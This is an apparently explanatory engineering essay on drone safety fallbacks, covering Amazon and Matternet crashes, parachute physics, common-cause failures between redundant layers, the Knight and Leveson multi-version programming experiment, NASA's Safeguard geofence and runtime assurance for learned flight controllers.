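Suppose the backup controller fails once in 10,000 hours. The chance that it fails during those six minutes is then one in 100,000. If landing at an unfamiliar spot injures someone once in 10,000 landings, flying home is at least ten times safer. This holds only if the backup does not share the original fault, such as an incorrect altitude reading.

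The drone also needs enough battery charge to complete an emergency landing. In November 2023 an MK27-2, a version of Amazon's older drone, delivered a package to a practice site in Pendleton and began to climb. Its software registered low voltage and started an "urgent land maneuver", according to the NTSB narrative in Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 347993* (2023). The battery, which staff had installed without enough charge, ran down during the landing attempt, and the drone lost power and hit the ground.

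In that crash, the monitor worked and triggered a sensible fallback, but too late for the energy that remained. A vertical landing from 197 feet takes 35 seconds on ESA's profile for the MK30, and the propellers carry the drone's whole weight throughout. A low-battery monitor has to act while the drone can still hover for at least that long, with a margin for wind and a second attempt. Checking the charge before launch is easier, since a drone on its pad can be switched off safely.

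### Losing a motor

On a drone with six propellers, three usually turn in each direction so that their twisting forces cancel out while it hovers. When one motor stops, the drone tips towards it. The controller can restore the balance by slowing the opposite motor, which leaves four motors to carry nearly all the weight.

In the simplest case, where the opposite motor also stops, each of the four must produce a quarter of the total thrust instead of a sixth, or 50 percent more than before. The power that an ideal propeller needs grows with its thrust to the power of 1.5, so the total changes as follows:

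New power ÷ old power = √(6 ÷ 4) ≈ 1.22

The drone therefore uses about 22 percent more power to hover. It needs motors with enough reserve thrust, a controller that reacts before the drone tips too far, and a battery that can supply the extra power until it lands.

The STSB says that an ordinary four-motor drone that loses one motor must crash or at least resort to an emergency system such as a parachute. If each motor fails once in 1,600 hours on average, one of the four fails about once in 400 hours. For a six-motor drone, the STSB puts the chance of losing two motors at one in 85,333 per hour.

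That estimate counts each pair of motors twice, so under its own assumptions the risk is about half as large. But it assumes that one failure does not make another more likely, which is optimistic when the surviving motors have to work 50 percent harder.

In Amazon's motor-out tests, software stops one of the MK30's motors and the drone has to return to its launch site. Amazon gives no success rate for these tests, and stopping a motor this way does not shake the aircraft as a broken propeller would.

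### The MK27 that fell 160 feet

An MK27 crashed in Pendleton in June 2021 after one of its six motors stopped while it was changing from a vertical climb to forward flight, according to Soper and Day, who quote an FAA report. An automatic function that should have landed the drone did not work. The drone flipped upside down, and a stabilising function failed as well. It fell about 160 feet (49 metres) and caught fire.

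The timing was bad because, during the change to forward flight, the wings do not yet carry the drone's weight and the propellers no longer point straight up. If the drone then turns upside down, its thrust points at the ground, so adding power speeds up the fall until the controller has turned it upright again. A free fall from 160 feet takes only about three seconds.

Accounts of the failure and the fire differ slightly. DroneXL (2022) attributes the crash to the drone's "motors" rather than to one motor, and quotes the FAA as describing an "intense lithium battery fire". The Independent's *Amazon delivery drone sparked fire when it crashed into Oregon field* quotes the FAA as saying that "several acres of wheat stubble field were soon on fire". Soper and Day put the total at 25 acres. Both figures can be right, because the FAA was describing the fire soon after it started.

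The quoted passages do not explain why the two safety functions failed. The functions may have had separate faults, or the drone may already have been at an angle or speed from which neither could recover it. Soper and Day report that the failures led federal regulators to question whether the drone was airworthy.

An MK27 had lost a propeller the month before and crashed upside down with its other motors still running. Amazon employees cleared the wreckage before they notified federal officials, so nobody inspected it at the site. The FAA advised the company not to disturb crash sites in future.

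Amazon's drones crashed almost monthly between May 2021 and February 2022, according to FAA records cited in *Amazon drone deliveries nearly ready for prime time* (Banse and Sierra, 2022). Amazon said that the crashes involved a retired model and that it expected such events when testing drones beyond their limits. The manager of the test range called the number of crashes tiny compared with the number of flights.

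The crash is a serious result because the drone lost one motor, a failure its automatic landing was meant to handle. Amazon is right, though, that a test range is the place to discover that a fallback fails. Amazon lists MK30 motor-out tests in vertical and horizontal flight but not in the transition between them, which is when the MK27 failed.

### Landing away from base

If flying home is too risky or impossible, an MK30 can make a safe contingent landing. Amazon lists sudden high winds, dusty conditions, a cell tower outage, emergency air traffic and multiple failures in redundant systems as possible triggers. The drone changes from forward to vertical flight along its planned route, then descends slowly while its cameras and radar scan the ground for people, animals, obstacles and unsuitable terrain. If the spot below is not clear, it searches for another nearby.

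*Amazon Prime Air*, a summary by the German technology news site Heise, adds that the drone hovers before it searches for a landing spot and keeps checking the spot as it lands. On ESA's profile, slowing to a hover and landing together take 65 seconds, and searching for a second or third spot takes additional time.

Amazon calls the procedure "a planned capability, not an emergency response". That description is fair when a cell tower fails and everything on the drone still works, but less convincing when several redundant systems have failed and the drone must land at an unprepared site. The danger also continues after landing, because a resident or a dog may reach the drone before Amazon's recovery team does.

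### How a drone chooses a landing spot

Planners can choose emergency landing spots before the flight and store their coordinates, or the drone can search for a spot with its own sensors when it needs one.

For Matternet's M2, a four-motor drone that carries medical samples, planners choose the landing spots in advance. The FAA's *Exemption No. 18339D* (2023) summarises how UPS Flight Forward, UPS's drone delivery arm, described the arrangement in its petition. Each route has "safety zones", which the FAA calls alternate landing areas. If the drone loses its control link because the main flight management computer has failed for longer than a set time, it flies to the nearest zone and lands.

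Landing at a stored spot requires no obstacle detection, but the drone has to know its position and have enough battery to get there. The spot may also have changed. The crane at Tolleson went up within about an hour of a ground crew's inspection, and a parked van could block a landing zone much faster. Stored spots suit a fixed route between two hospitals better than deliveries to thousands of backyards.

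A drone that searches for a landing site in flight can detect obstacles such as a parked van, but it has to reject most of the ground below. Software usually divides the area into patches and discards those that are too steep, rough, small or close to a person. It then ranks the rest by how safe they look and how much energy the drone needs to reach them.

A patch must be much larger than the drone. If the drone extends one metre from its centre, its position may be wrong by two metres, and the designer wants five metres of clear space around it, the patch must have a radius of eight metres. That is about 200 square metres, which many suburban yards cannot provide.

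### When the landing depends on the failed sensors

If the drone is landing because its perception system has failed, for example by missing an obstacle, an in-flight search for a landing spot relies on that same system to identify clear ground. Amazon lists dust among the reasons for a safe contingent landing, but dust can also obscure the view of the cameras used to choose the spot. Radar works better in dust but produces a coarser picture. Amazon does not explain whether the drone can complete the procedure on radar alone.

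Even a working perception system is less reliable in an emergency than in a normal delivery. A customer's delivery spot has usually been screened beforehand, so it is probably clear before the drone arrives. In an emergency, the drone may have to search a random neighbourhood, where most patches are roofs, roads, trees or gardens with something in them. The more unsafe patches the system checks, the more chances it has to misclassify one as clear.

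In this example, the system correctly recognises 95 percent of clear patches, and 1 percent of delivery spots and 90 percent of random patches are unsafe. The table shows how often a patch that the system calls clear is actually unsafe. All the rates are illustrative.

| Unsafe patches the system misses | Delivery spot | Random patch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (healthy) | 1 in 4,700 | 1 in 6 |
| 20% (degraded) | 1 in 470 | 2 in 3 |

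For a random patch and a healthy system, the calculation is:

(0.90 × 0.02) ÷ (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.16, or about 1 in 6

If the system is degraded, most of the patches it classifies as clear would be unsafe, and checking again during the descent may just repeat the error.

A designer can avoid this circularity by having the drone choose a landing spot without relying on the suspect sensors. After a perception fault, the drone could fly to a stored landing zone or back to its pad, where people control the ground. A simple geometric detector like the one Bansal and colleagues designed could check the spot separately. After a position fault, the drone may be unable to find a stored zone, but it can still look for a clear patch below. The monitor therefore has to report which function has failed.

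### A drone above and a cart below

Two sound safety rules can also conflict. This happened in Pendleton on 21 February 2025, when Amazon was testing a safe contingent landing during the climb that follows a delivery. The MK30 drone had a cart below it and a second drone above it.

According to the NTSB, the MK30 detected the other drone and descended. It struck the cart on the way down, came to rest on the ground, and then made the unplanned climb that ended in the crash. The sky was clear and the wind was only 6 knots.

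Descending is a reasonable way to avoid an aircraft above, and staying up is a reasonable way to avoid a cart below. Whether a drone can do both depends on the gap between them:

Lowest safe height = obstacle height + clearance

Highest safe height = height of the other aircraft − separation

If the cart is one metre tall and the drone needs two metres of clearance, it must stay above three metres. If the other drone is at 10 metres and the required separation is eight, the MK30 must stay below two. No height satisfies both rules, so the software has to move sideways or accept less room on one side. (The NTSB does not give the real distances.)

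In a yard, a drone that moves sideways to avoid another aircraft may hit a tree, so sometimes the best choice is to hover, sound an alarm and accept a smaller gap until the other aircraft has passed. Hitting a cart slowly may even be better than a mid-air collision that brings down two drones. But the drone could also hit something else in the delivery area, including a child, and the software can compare the two dangers only if it can identify what is below.

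The NTSB does not state whether the MK30 had detected the cart. If it had not, the drone needs better detection. If it had, avoiding the other drone took priority over avoiding the cart, and the rule for choosing between fallbacks needs to change. In either case, a fixed ranking of fallbacks is not enough. Before the drone starts to descend, the monitor should check the descent path as strictly as it checks the main system's commands.

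The unplanned climb was a separate problem. A fallback that ends in a landing is safe only if the drone stays on the ground. If Amazon makes the software slower to register a landing, false detections like those of December 2024 become less likely, but unplanned climbs could become more likely.

### Descending by parachute

A parachute can protect people on the ground when a drone can no longer fly. On the M2, an electric current melts a wire that holds a spring-loaded parachute in its container. The parachute comes out, the motors stop and a siren sounds. Matternet specifies a descent speed of 3 to 5 metres per second.

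A steady descent is one in which air resistance balances the drone's weight. This gives its speed:

v = √(2mg ÷ (ρCA))

Here ρ is the air density, C is a drag coefficient and A is the canopy's area. The speed grows with the square root of the mass, so the impact energy, ½mv², grows with the square of the mass. Under the same canopy, a drone twice as heavy hits the ground with four times the energy.

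A fully loaded M2 weighs 13.2 kilograms. At 5 metres per second, its impact energy is 165 joules, about twice the 80-joule limit. The STSB calculated about 118 joules for an empty M2 and concluded that the drone was a significant danger to people on the ground even with a working parachute.

An MK30 under the same canopy would come down at 8.4 metres per second with an energy of about 1,300 joules. To land with less than 80 joules, it would need a canopy with 16 times the area, which would add weight and bulk to a drone that carries small packages. Amazon does not mention a parachute in its accounts of the MK30's safe contingent landing and failure tests.

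A parachute also needs height, and is no help at 4 metres because the drone would hit the ground in under a second. When the parachute opens higher up, the drone drifts with the wind, and nobody can steer it away from a road or a playground. From 60 metres, a descent at 5 metres per second takes 12 seconds, and a wind of 8 metres per second, the M2's limit, would carry the drone almost 100 metres.

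### Two parachute descents in Zurich

Two M2s came down in Zurich in 2019 while flying for Swiss Post. The STSB's *Summarischer Bericht* describes the January accident, in which a drone was carrying blood samples across Lake Zurich at a height of about 60 metres. A connector very probably short-circuited and cut the power to the GPS receiver and a landing sensor. Five seconds later, the drone stopped its motors and opened its parachute. It came down on the lake at about 4 metres per second, sank, and was recovered from a depth of 20 metres. The samples survived and nobody was hurt.

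The drone's safety mechanisms did what Matternet had designed them to do, and according to IPC (2019), an association of postal companies, they "worked flawlessly". But the STSB questioned the design. The drone was still flying steadily when it stopped its own motors, and the STSB wrote in its later report on the May accident that a landing under power had not been fundamentally impossible.

The M2 opened its parachute automatically after any of the following:

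- failure of the main battery
- an unusual angle or rate of descent
- a deviation of more than 100 metres to the side
- a breach of its height limit
- loss of the GPS signal for more than five seconds

A drone that has lost a propeller probably has no better option than its parachute. If it has only lost GPS, it can usually still hold itself level and measure its height with a barometer, so it could descend slowly under power, although it would drift. Matternet had set the parachute to open for both faults. The person supervising the flight could order the drone to land, hover, continue or return, but could not open the parachute. In January, that person had no chance to intervene before it opened.

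The parachute also depended on a small separate battery and its control unit. If either had failed, the drone would have hit the ground with about 6.5 kilojoules of energy from 60 metres, or 13 kilojoules from 120 metres, the height at which it flew over inhabited areas. After the accident, Matternet replaced the connector and fitted two GPS receivers with redundant power. It then cut power to one receiver in test flights and confirmed that the drone could keep flying.

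### The parachute that came off

On 9 May 2019, another M2 was returning without a load to the University Hospital of Zurich. About 47 seconds after take-off, its motion sensors recorded strong vibrations, and it began to pitch back and forth. The STSB could not determine the cause, but thought a bird strike or earlier propeller damage was most likely.

The drone had three motion-sensing units, but its software could run only two parallel calculations, using one unit for each. When the two results diverged too far, the software could not determine which was wrong, so it opened the parachute. The unused third unit still agreed with one of the two in use.

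Matternet left that unit out because it had differed from the other two on test flights in January. Newer flight software could compare all three. That might have given the drone more time, but if a propeller really was damaged, a four-motor drone would probably have needed the parachute anyway.

The parachute opened about 100 metres above a wood. The rope joining it to the drone ran over a sharp edge on the frame, and the jolt of the opening canopy cut the rope. The parachute drifted into trees about 330 metres away. The drone fell to the forest floor with no braking, about 50 metres from two kindergarten teachers and a group of children. None of them heard the siren, and nobody was hurt.

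With its parachute attached, the empty drone should have hit the ground with about 118 joules. Without it, the energy from 100 metres was about 11,000 joules, ignoring air resistance. (The STSB's log puts the impact two seconds after the parachute command, but a free fall from that height takes 4.5 seconds, so either the height or the timing must be wrong.)

The monitor and the release mechanism both worked, but the fallback still failed because of a metal edge. The flight software could not have detected that weakness, and it could not have offered another option because the motors had already stopped. A bench test of the parachute ejection might also have missed the weakness, because the rope takes its full load only when the canopy slows a falling aircraft.

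Swissinfo's *Swiss Post refines safety processes after drone crash* reports that Swiss Post stopped all its drone flights. Matternet removed the sharp edges, covered the contact areas with steel, added a second rope and fitted a louder siren. It also reduced the drone's maximum speed by 20 percent and changed which motion sensors the software used.

The STSB went further and recommended that the drone try to end the flight in a controlled way before opening the parachute. By 2023 the M2 had some options short of the parachute. UPS Flight Forward told the FAA that its remote pilots could order the drone to hold, reverse course, resume or make an emergency landing, and that the safety zones were available after some computer failures. The parachute still opens automatically if the drone leaves its geofence or can no longer fly safely.

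Amazon's MK30 has more motors and relies on its perception system to find a place to land, while Matternet's M2 relies on stored landing zones and a parachute. The parachute works without cameras or motors but leaves no control over where the drone lands. The FAA required Wing to have a working "land now" function, which at least lets the pilot choose a powered landing.

### Cutting the motors on purpose

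Shutting down the motors is the last resort. It might be justified if a drone with no working controller or parachute were flying over empty ground towards a crowd or an airport. It takes effect at once, and it works even if almost everything else on the drone has failed.

An MK30 that loses power at 66 metres while cruising at 30 metres per second travels about 110 metres forward as it falls, if air resistance is ignored. Its forward speed also adds about 17 kilojoules to the impact, for a total of about 41 kilojoules. Whoever orders the cut-off, or writes the rule for it, must consider the ground ahead of the drone as well as beneath it.

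The command to stop the propellers is also the right one at the end of every normal landing. A drone 30 centimetres above a lawn falls for only a quarter of a second, and stopping the propellers protects anyone nearby. The command therefore has to be available on every flight but almost impossible to trigger by mistake in the air.

One solution is to require two separate signals before the motors stop. Suppose each signal appears falsely on one flight in 10,000 and fails to appear one time in 1,000 when it should. With both required, a false cut-off happens on one flight in 100 million, but a necessary one fails about one time in 500. This trade-off suits a drone that rarely needs to cut its motors in flight, but the figure of one in 100 million holds only if nothing can cause both false signals at once.

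## What makes two safety layers independent, and what undermines it?

A designer who multiplies two small failure rates assumes that the failures are independent, so that one layer is no more likely to fail when the other has failed than at any other time. For a main system and its monitor, the rule that always holds is:

P(both fail) = P(main system fails) × P(monitor fails, given that the main system has failed)

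What matters most is how often the monitor fails when the main system is wrong. A monitor may work on 9,999 flights in 10,000 and still fail on most of the flights where the main system is wrong, for example because both take their height from the same lidar. When a single cause disables or misleads several layers at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

### The arithmetic of shared failures

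Suppose a drone has two channels, meaning two sets of equipment that can each prevent the same accident, and each fails on one flight in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both channels fail on one flight in 100 million. To allow for common causes, engineers often use the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fixed share of each channel's failures, β, affects both channels together and that the rest are independent:

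P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If p is 1 in 10,000 and β is 5 percent, this gives:

0.05 × 0.0001 + (0.95 × 0.0001)² = 0.000005 + 0.000000009 ≈ 5 in a million

That is 500 times the figure for independent channels. At Prime Air's 6,000 flights a day, double failures would go from one in about 46 years to one a month. The rates are illustrative, but the table shows that even a little sharing between channels makes an estimate that assumes independence far too low.

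| Share of failures that affect both channels | Both channels fail | Main-system failures that the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 900 |
| 1% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 |
| 5% | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 20 |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

Once shared failures dominate, making each channel ten times more reliable while β stays at 5 percent makes double failures ten times rarer, not 100 times. A third channel adds almost nothing if the common cause disables it too. Cutting β from 5 percent to 1 percent makes double failures five times rarer and may cost no more than a second power supply.

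### What two layers can share

The beta-factor model does not show where the shared failures come from. To find their sources, a designer has to trace everything that both layers use, including things on the ground.

| Shared item | How it can defeat both layers | A way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Both layers accept the same false reading | A second sensor that works on a different principle |
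| Power | One short circuit stops both | A separate battery and fuse |
| Clock | A timing fault makes both compare old data with new | A clock for each computer |
| Wiring | One loose connector cuts both signals | Separate connectors and cable routes |
| Position source | False satellite signals put both in the wrong place | Position from cameras or motion sensors |
| Software library | One bug in a map routine gives both the same wrong answer | Different libraries |
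| Training data | Two neural networks have both seen too little snow | Separately collected data, or a monitor with no learned parts |
| Requirements | Both follow the same mistaken rule correctly | A monitor whose rules come from the hazards, not the main system's specification |
| Engineers | One misunderstanding enters both designs | Separate teams and reviewers |
| Update pipeline | One faulty release changes both layers | Separate releases on different dates |

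The data and commands that pass between the layers can also make them less independent. On the Orca cargo drone, the command that stopped the motors also disabled the parachute monitor. Nagarajan and colleagues advise designers to protect the monitor from corruption by unassured data, including anything straight from the complex function. In the architecture they describe, the complex function's output goes directly to both the monitor and the switch, and the standard's working group was still discussing whether the input manager should check it first.

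An update pipeline differs from the other shared items because one release can put the same error on every drone overnight, whereas a connector usually fails on one drone at a time. The two MK30s that crashed four minutes apart in December 2024 were running the same update. An operator can limit the damage by installing each release on a few drones first. That should reveal an error that appears once in 1,000 flights, but probably not one that appears once in a million.

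### Physical, functional and development independence

Two layers are physically independent if no single physical event, such as a water leak, can disable both. They are functionally independent if they do different jobs or use different information, so that a mistake in one job's requirements does not affect the other. They have development independence if different people built them, with different code, tools and data.

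A design can have one of these properties without the others. Two identical computers at opposite ends of a drone are physically independent, but they contain the same bugs. Two programs written by different teams have development independence, but if they run on the same processor, both stop when it does. A lidar and a barometer work on different principles, but a shared fuse can cut power to both.

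Functional independence is becoming harder to achieve. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky observe in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* that engineers can now hardly find software-free alternatives for many functions, because even simple sensors contain software. A lidar and a barometer from different suppliers might therefore run the same signal-processing library. The contact switches on Amazon's older drone were a rare example of sensors without software.

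Learned components can also undermine development independence. Two teams can write their own training code and still start from the same public image collection or the same pretrained network. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the company MSBAI, warns that a second model used as a check often shares the first model's training lineage and blind spots. MSBAI has an interest in this argument because it sells an alternative based on fixed rules and physics, but the warning applies to any drone whose monitor learned from the main system's data.

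### Why separately built programs fail together

Two teams can avoid all contact and still produce programs that fail on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained this with a simple model in which a large population of programmers each write a program to the same specification. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of those programs that fail on it.

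Now choose two of the programs at random. On one particular input, the chance that both fail is θ(x) multiplied by itself. Averaging over all the inputs that the programs meet in use gives:

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared mean is the probability that two programs would both fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from input to input. It is positive unless every input is equally hard, so separately built programs will, on average, fail together more often than independence predicts, even if nobody copied anything.

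Suppose two separate teams each build an obstacle detector for the same camera. In 99 percent of yards, neither detector misses anything. The other 1 percent have a thin cable above a lawn, which each detector has a 1 percent chance of missing.

Mean difficulty = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Squared mean = 0.0001² = 0.00000001

Variance = 0.01 × 0.01² − 0.0001² = 0.00000099

P(both miss) = 0.00000001 + 0.00000099 = 0.000001

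Each detector fails in one yard in 10,000, but both fail in one yard in a million, which is 100 times the figure for independent detectors. The result depends on how concentrated the difficulty is:

| Share of yards that are hard | Chance that a detector misses the obstacle in a hard yard | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
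| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |

In every row, each detector alone fails in one yard in 10,000, so a designer who tested one detector at a time could not tell the four cases apart.

Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of input difficulty, so they tried distributions they thought reasonable. In their main example, about 99 percent of inputs cause no failures, and even the hardest cause only one program in ten to fail. By their formula, two programs would still fail together about 145 times as often as independent ones. To get a majority vote that fails less than once in a billion runs, a designer would need 17 versions instead of the five needed if failures were independent.

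They also found cases where extra versions do harm. If 60 percent of programs fail on an input, a vote among many programs is more likely to be wrong than a single program is.

The formula describes the average over many pairs, and a particular pair may do better or worse. It also assumes that both programs come from the same population. If two layers work in different ways, each has its own pattern of difficulty, and the covariance of the two patterns replaces the variance:

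P(both fail) = (mean of θ₁ × mean of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

Two layers can do better than independent ones if the covariance between their failures is negative, for instance if the glare that hampers a camera seldom coincides with the wind noise that hampers a microphone. This is a good mathematical reason to prefer a monitor that works differently from the main system over a second version of that system.

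### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Eckhardt and Lee's argument was theoretical. In 1986, Knight and Leveson published a direct test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program from the same specification, which had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked alone, could not discuss the project with each other, and emailed their questions so that hints would not spread.

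The result was 27 programs, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine. Each had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million more random cases. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from the output of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

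Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 7 in 10,000. If they had failed independently, two or more would have been expected to fail together on about 127 of the million cases, but they did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once.

One Virginia program failed 323 times, and an Irvine program failed in all of the same cases. The Irvine program failed 936 times in total, so independent failures would have coincided less than once on average. The common faults involved programs from both universities, so a shared classroom is unlikely to explain them.

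The faults were ordinary human errors. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer tested whether the angle between them was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed every time the second did.

According to Knight and Leveson's later figures, a majority vote among three of the programs still failed roughly 17 times less often than a single program, at about 4 times in 100,000 on average. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once in a million. A second version can therefore help a drone designer a great deal, but far less than multiplying the versions' failure rates would suggest.

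### The replies to the experiment

The strongest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of the method, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, almost five years after first presenting their results. Knight and Leveson chose which of the critics' passages to quote, so the critics' full case may be stronger than it appears there.

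The critics also argued that better development would have removed most of the shared faults. They called the programming process casual and the 200 tests inadequate. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had also tested their own programs, and that these programs were more reliable than those in any UCLA study with published failure rates. They accepted that their procedures were not good enough for life-critical software, but said that nobody had shown that stricter ones would reduce shared failures.

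The critics also pointed to a UCLA study of six versions, in which only one identical pair appeared among the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because a vote is defeated when two programs fail on the same input. Their own programs often did so through faults that looked unrelated. The UCLA researchers had not published the failure data needed to test for independence.

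A third dispute was about scale, since the Virginia and Irvine programs were only a few hundred lines long. Knight and Leveson noted that the UCLA programs were also small by industrial standards. UCLA's specification was 64 pages long, against six, but the extra length came from prescribing algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers less room to differ.

Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument about independence. A NASA-led group that included one of their critics tested 20 programs from four universities and also had to reject the assumption of independence, as reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The critics were right that student programs for one problem cannot provide a failure rate for professional flight software, but Knight and Leveson had acknowledged this in 1986.

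Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that Airbus uses differently written software on its A320, A330 and A340. But Boeing decided against separately written versions for the 777, because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that help catch mistakes in the requirements. (The 777's simpler secondary controller, which Sha described, is a different kind of protection.) Keeping teams apart can therefore reduce the coding errors that two versions share, but make errors in their common requirements more likely.

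Even identical copies of a program can avoid failing together on some bugs if they don't run in step. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, whose machines ran two loosely synchronised copies of the same software. The second copy let the system survive 82 percent of software failures, because many bugs appear only when a computer's memory is in an unusual state. For the same reason, a drone's backup computer might keep running after the primary crashes.

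Cost used to be the main obstacle to writing several versions of a program. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with them again because language models write code cheaply. If one model writes all the versions, though, they may well repeat its characteristic mistakes and be less independent than they look.

### Safeguard, a geofence outside the autopilot

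Many drones have a geofence inside the autopilot, so if the autopilot's position estimate is wrong, the geofence uses the wrong position too. Engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center developed Safeguard to avoid this. It is a small unit with its own processor and positioning equipment, and it works independently of the autopilot.

Before a flight, an operator loads the areas the drone must stay inside and the areas it must avoid. During the flight, Safeguard tracks the drone and predicts where it would land if the motors stopped. It gives a warning as the drone approaches a boundary. If the drone keeps going, Safeguard cuts the motors while the predicted impact point is still inside the approved area. The engineers used mathematical proof to verify the boundary calculations, which is practical because the calculations involve little more than geometry.

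The design provides good functional and development independence from the autopilot, and partial physical independence. It still depends on several things:

- **Position signals.** NASA intended Safeguard to work with or without GPS. A version that relied on satellites alone would be open to the same jamming and false signals as the autopilot.
- **Boundary data.** If the operator draws the route and the boundary from the same faulty map, both will be wrong in the same place.
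- **Height and speed.** If a drone loses power at 66 metres while flying at 30 metres per second but Safeguard takes the height to be 50 metres, the drone will land about 14 metres beyond the predicted point, and possibly outside the boundary.
- **The connection to the motors.** Safeguard needs power, and its cut-off signal has to reach the motors through a circuit that a crash, water or poor installation could damage.

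Safeguard also brings a new risk, because a false alarm would make a healthy drone fall. Its rules cover containment, which is only one part of safety, so a drone could hit a cable in the middle of its approved area without breaking any of them.

### When a company replaces the learned controller

Run-time assurance should let a company retrain its controller without repeating the whole safety argument. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (September 2026), Wan, Xie and colleagues worked out when this is true. Their paper is a draft (version 0.5) with proofs but no experiments, so its results are provisional. They call the controller a "generator" because it generates proposals for the monitor to accept or reject.

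A common way to certify such a monitor breaks the promise. Engineers test how often the monitor wrongly accepts a single unsafe proposal and treat that rate, α, as the risk. But many learned controllers make several proposals, or try again after a rejection. If all the proposals are unsafe and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of k proposals is:

1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

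Suppose a drone needs an emergency landing spot, every spot within reach is unsafe, and the monitor wrongly accepts 5 percent of unsafe spots. A controller that proposes one spot has a 5 percent chance of getting a wrong approval. If the monitor's errors are independent between proposals, the chance rises to 40 percent with ten proposals and 92 percent with 50. An update that made the controller propose more spots could therefore make the drone much less safe, even with the monitor unchanged. Retrying adds no risk if the monitor's errors are fully shared between proposals, but a designer can't count on that.

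As a remedy, Wan and colleagues have the monitor calculate the whole set of acceptable actions from its own information. The engineers then limit the probability that the set contains any unsafe action. If that probability is at most 5 percent, no controller can raise the risk of an unsafe action at that decision above 5 percent, however many actions it proposes or however well it exploits the monitor's weaknesses.

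For a whole flight, the draft gives this limit:

P(safety violation) ≤ Γ + Σε + η

- Γ is the probability that the drone's true state ever falls outside the range of states that the monitor considers possible.
- Σε adds up, over all decisions, the probability that the monitor accepts an action that is not safe for every state in that range. It is zero if a fixed calculation always enforces the rule.
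- η is the risk that remains in the design-time safety argument, including the argument for the fallback.

The limit doesn't depend on any property of the controller, so the argument still holds when the controller is replaced, if these conditions hold. The controller must also have no route to the motors that bypasses the check. A rule that skips the check whenever the controller reports high confidence would create such a route, and neural networks can be wrong even when they report high confidence.

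These conditions are hard to meet in practice. The range of possible states has to be valid for every controller, so a range that engineers calibrated only on flights with the old controller may not hold for the new one. If a single update changes both the controller and the software that estimates position, the company has to repeat at least the part of the argument that covers this range. The proofs also cover only one monitor on one route to the motors, but a drone may have several.

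A second result concerns cases that the sensors can hardly tell apart, such as a clear yard and one with an almost invisible cable:

a + r + δ ≥ 1

Here, a is the chance that the monitor allows a descent when the cable is there, and r is the chance that it refuses one when the yard is clear. The term δ measures how different the sensor data are in the two cases, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. If δ is 0.01 and the designer wants a to be at most 0.01, r must be at least 0.98, so the monitor would have to reject at least 98 percent of the clear yards that look like this.

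A better algorithm cannot avoid that limit if it uses the same data. The designer needs either a sensor that distinguishes the two cases or an action that is safe in both, such as climbing back up the path the drone just descended.

### Common-mode analysis

Aircraft engineers search for shared causes with a method called common-mode analysis. SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, describes it in ARP4761A, its 2023 guidelines for assessing the safety of civil aircraft. The analysis usually begins with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could combine to cause it. Wherever the tree shows two failures that must happen together, analysts have to justify treating them as independent.

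A fault tree for a hard landing might require both a false altitude in the main system and a monitor that fails to detect it. Analysts would use a checklist to look for possible common causes of the two failures, including design, manufacture, installation, maintenance and the environment. They would ask whether the two layers use the same lidar, share a power supply or receive the same software release. For each common cause they find, they would change the design or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

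ARP4761A pairs this with two related methods. A zonal analysis examines parts that sit close together, where one overheating battery could damage several of them. A particular-risks analysis examines events such as fire, lightning and bird strikes, which can affect separate systems at once.

These methods are good at finding shared items that appear in a drawing, a parts list or a development record, but much worse at finding causes that nobody thought to put on the checklist. They also produce a reasoned judgement rather than a measured value of β, so two competent teams could examine the same drone and disagree about whether its layers are independent enough.

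Hard inputs are the most serious gap. The Virginia program that failed 323 times and the Irvine program that failed on all the same inputs had different authors, computers and compilers. On a checklist, their development would have looked highly independent except for their common specification, which Knight and Leveson did not think had caused the shared faults. The same problem can be even harder to find in two neural networks, because no line of code marks what they both fail to recognise.

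The most direct way to find such overlaps is to run both layers on the same flights and count how often the monitor misses a failure of the main system. But if the main system fails on one flight in 10,000, collecting 1,000 failures would take ten million flights, or more than four years at Prime Air's current rate. For the most reliable systems, Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence. A manufacturer can create failures on purpose, for instance by hanging cables in test yards, but its sample will then contain only the kinds of failure its engineers have imagined.

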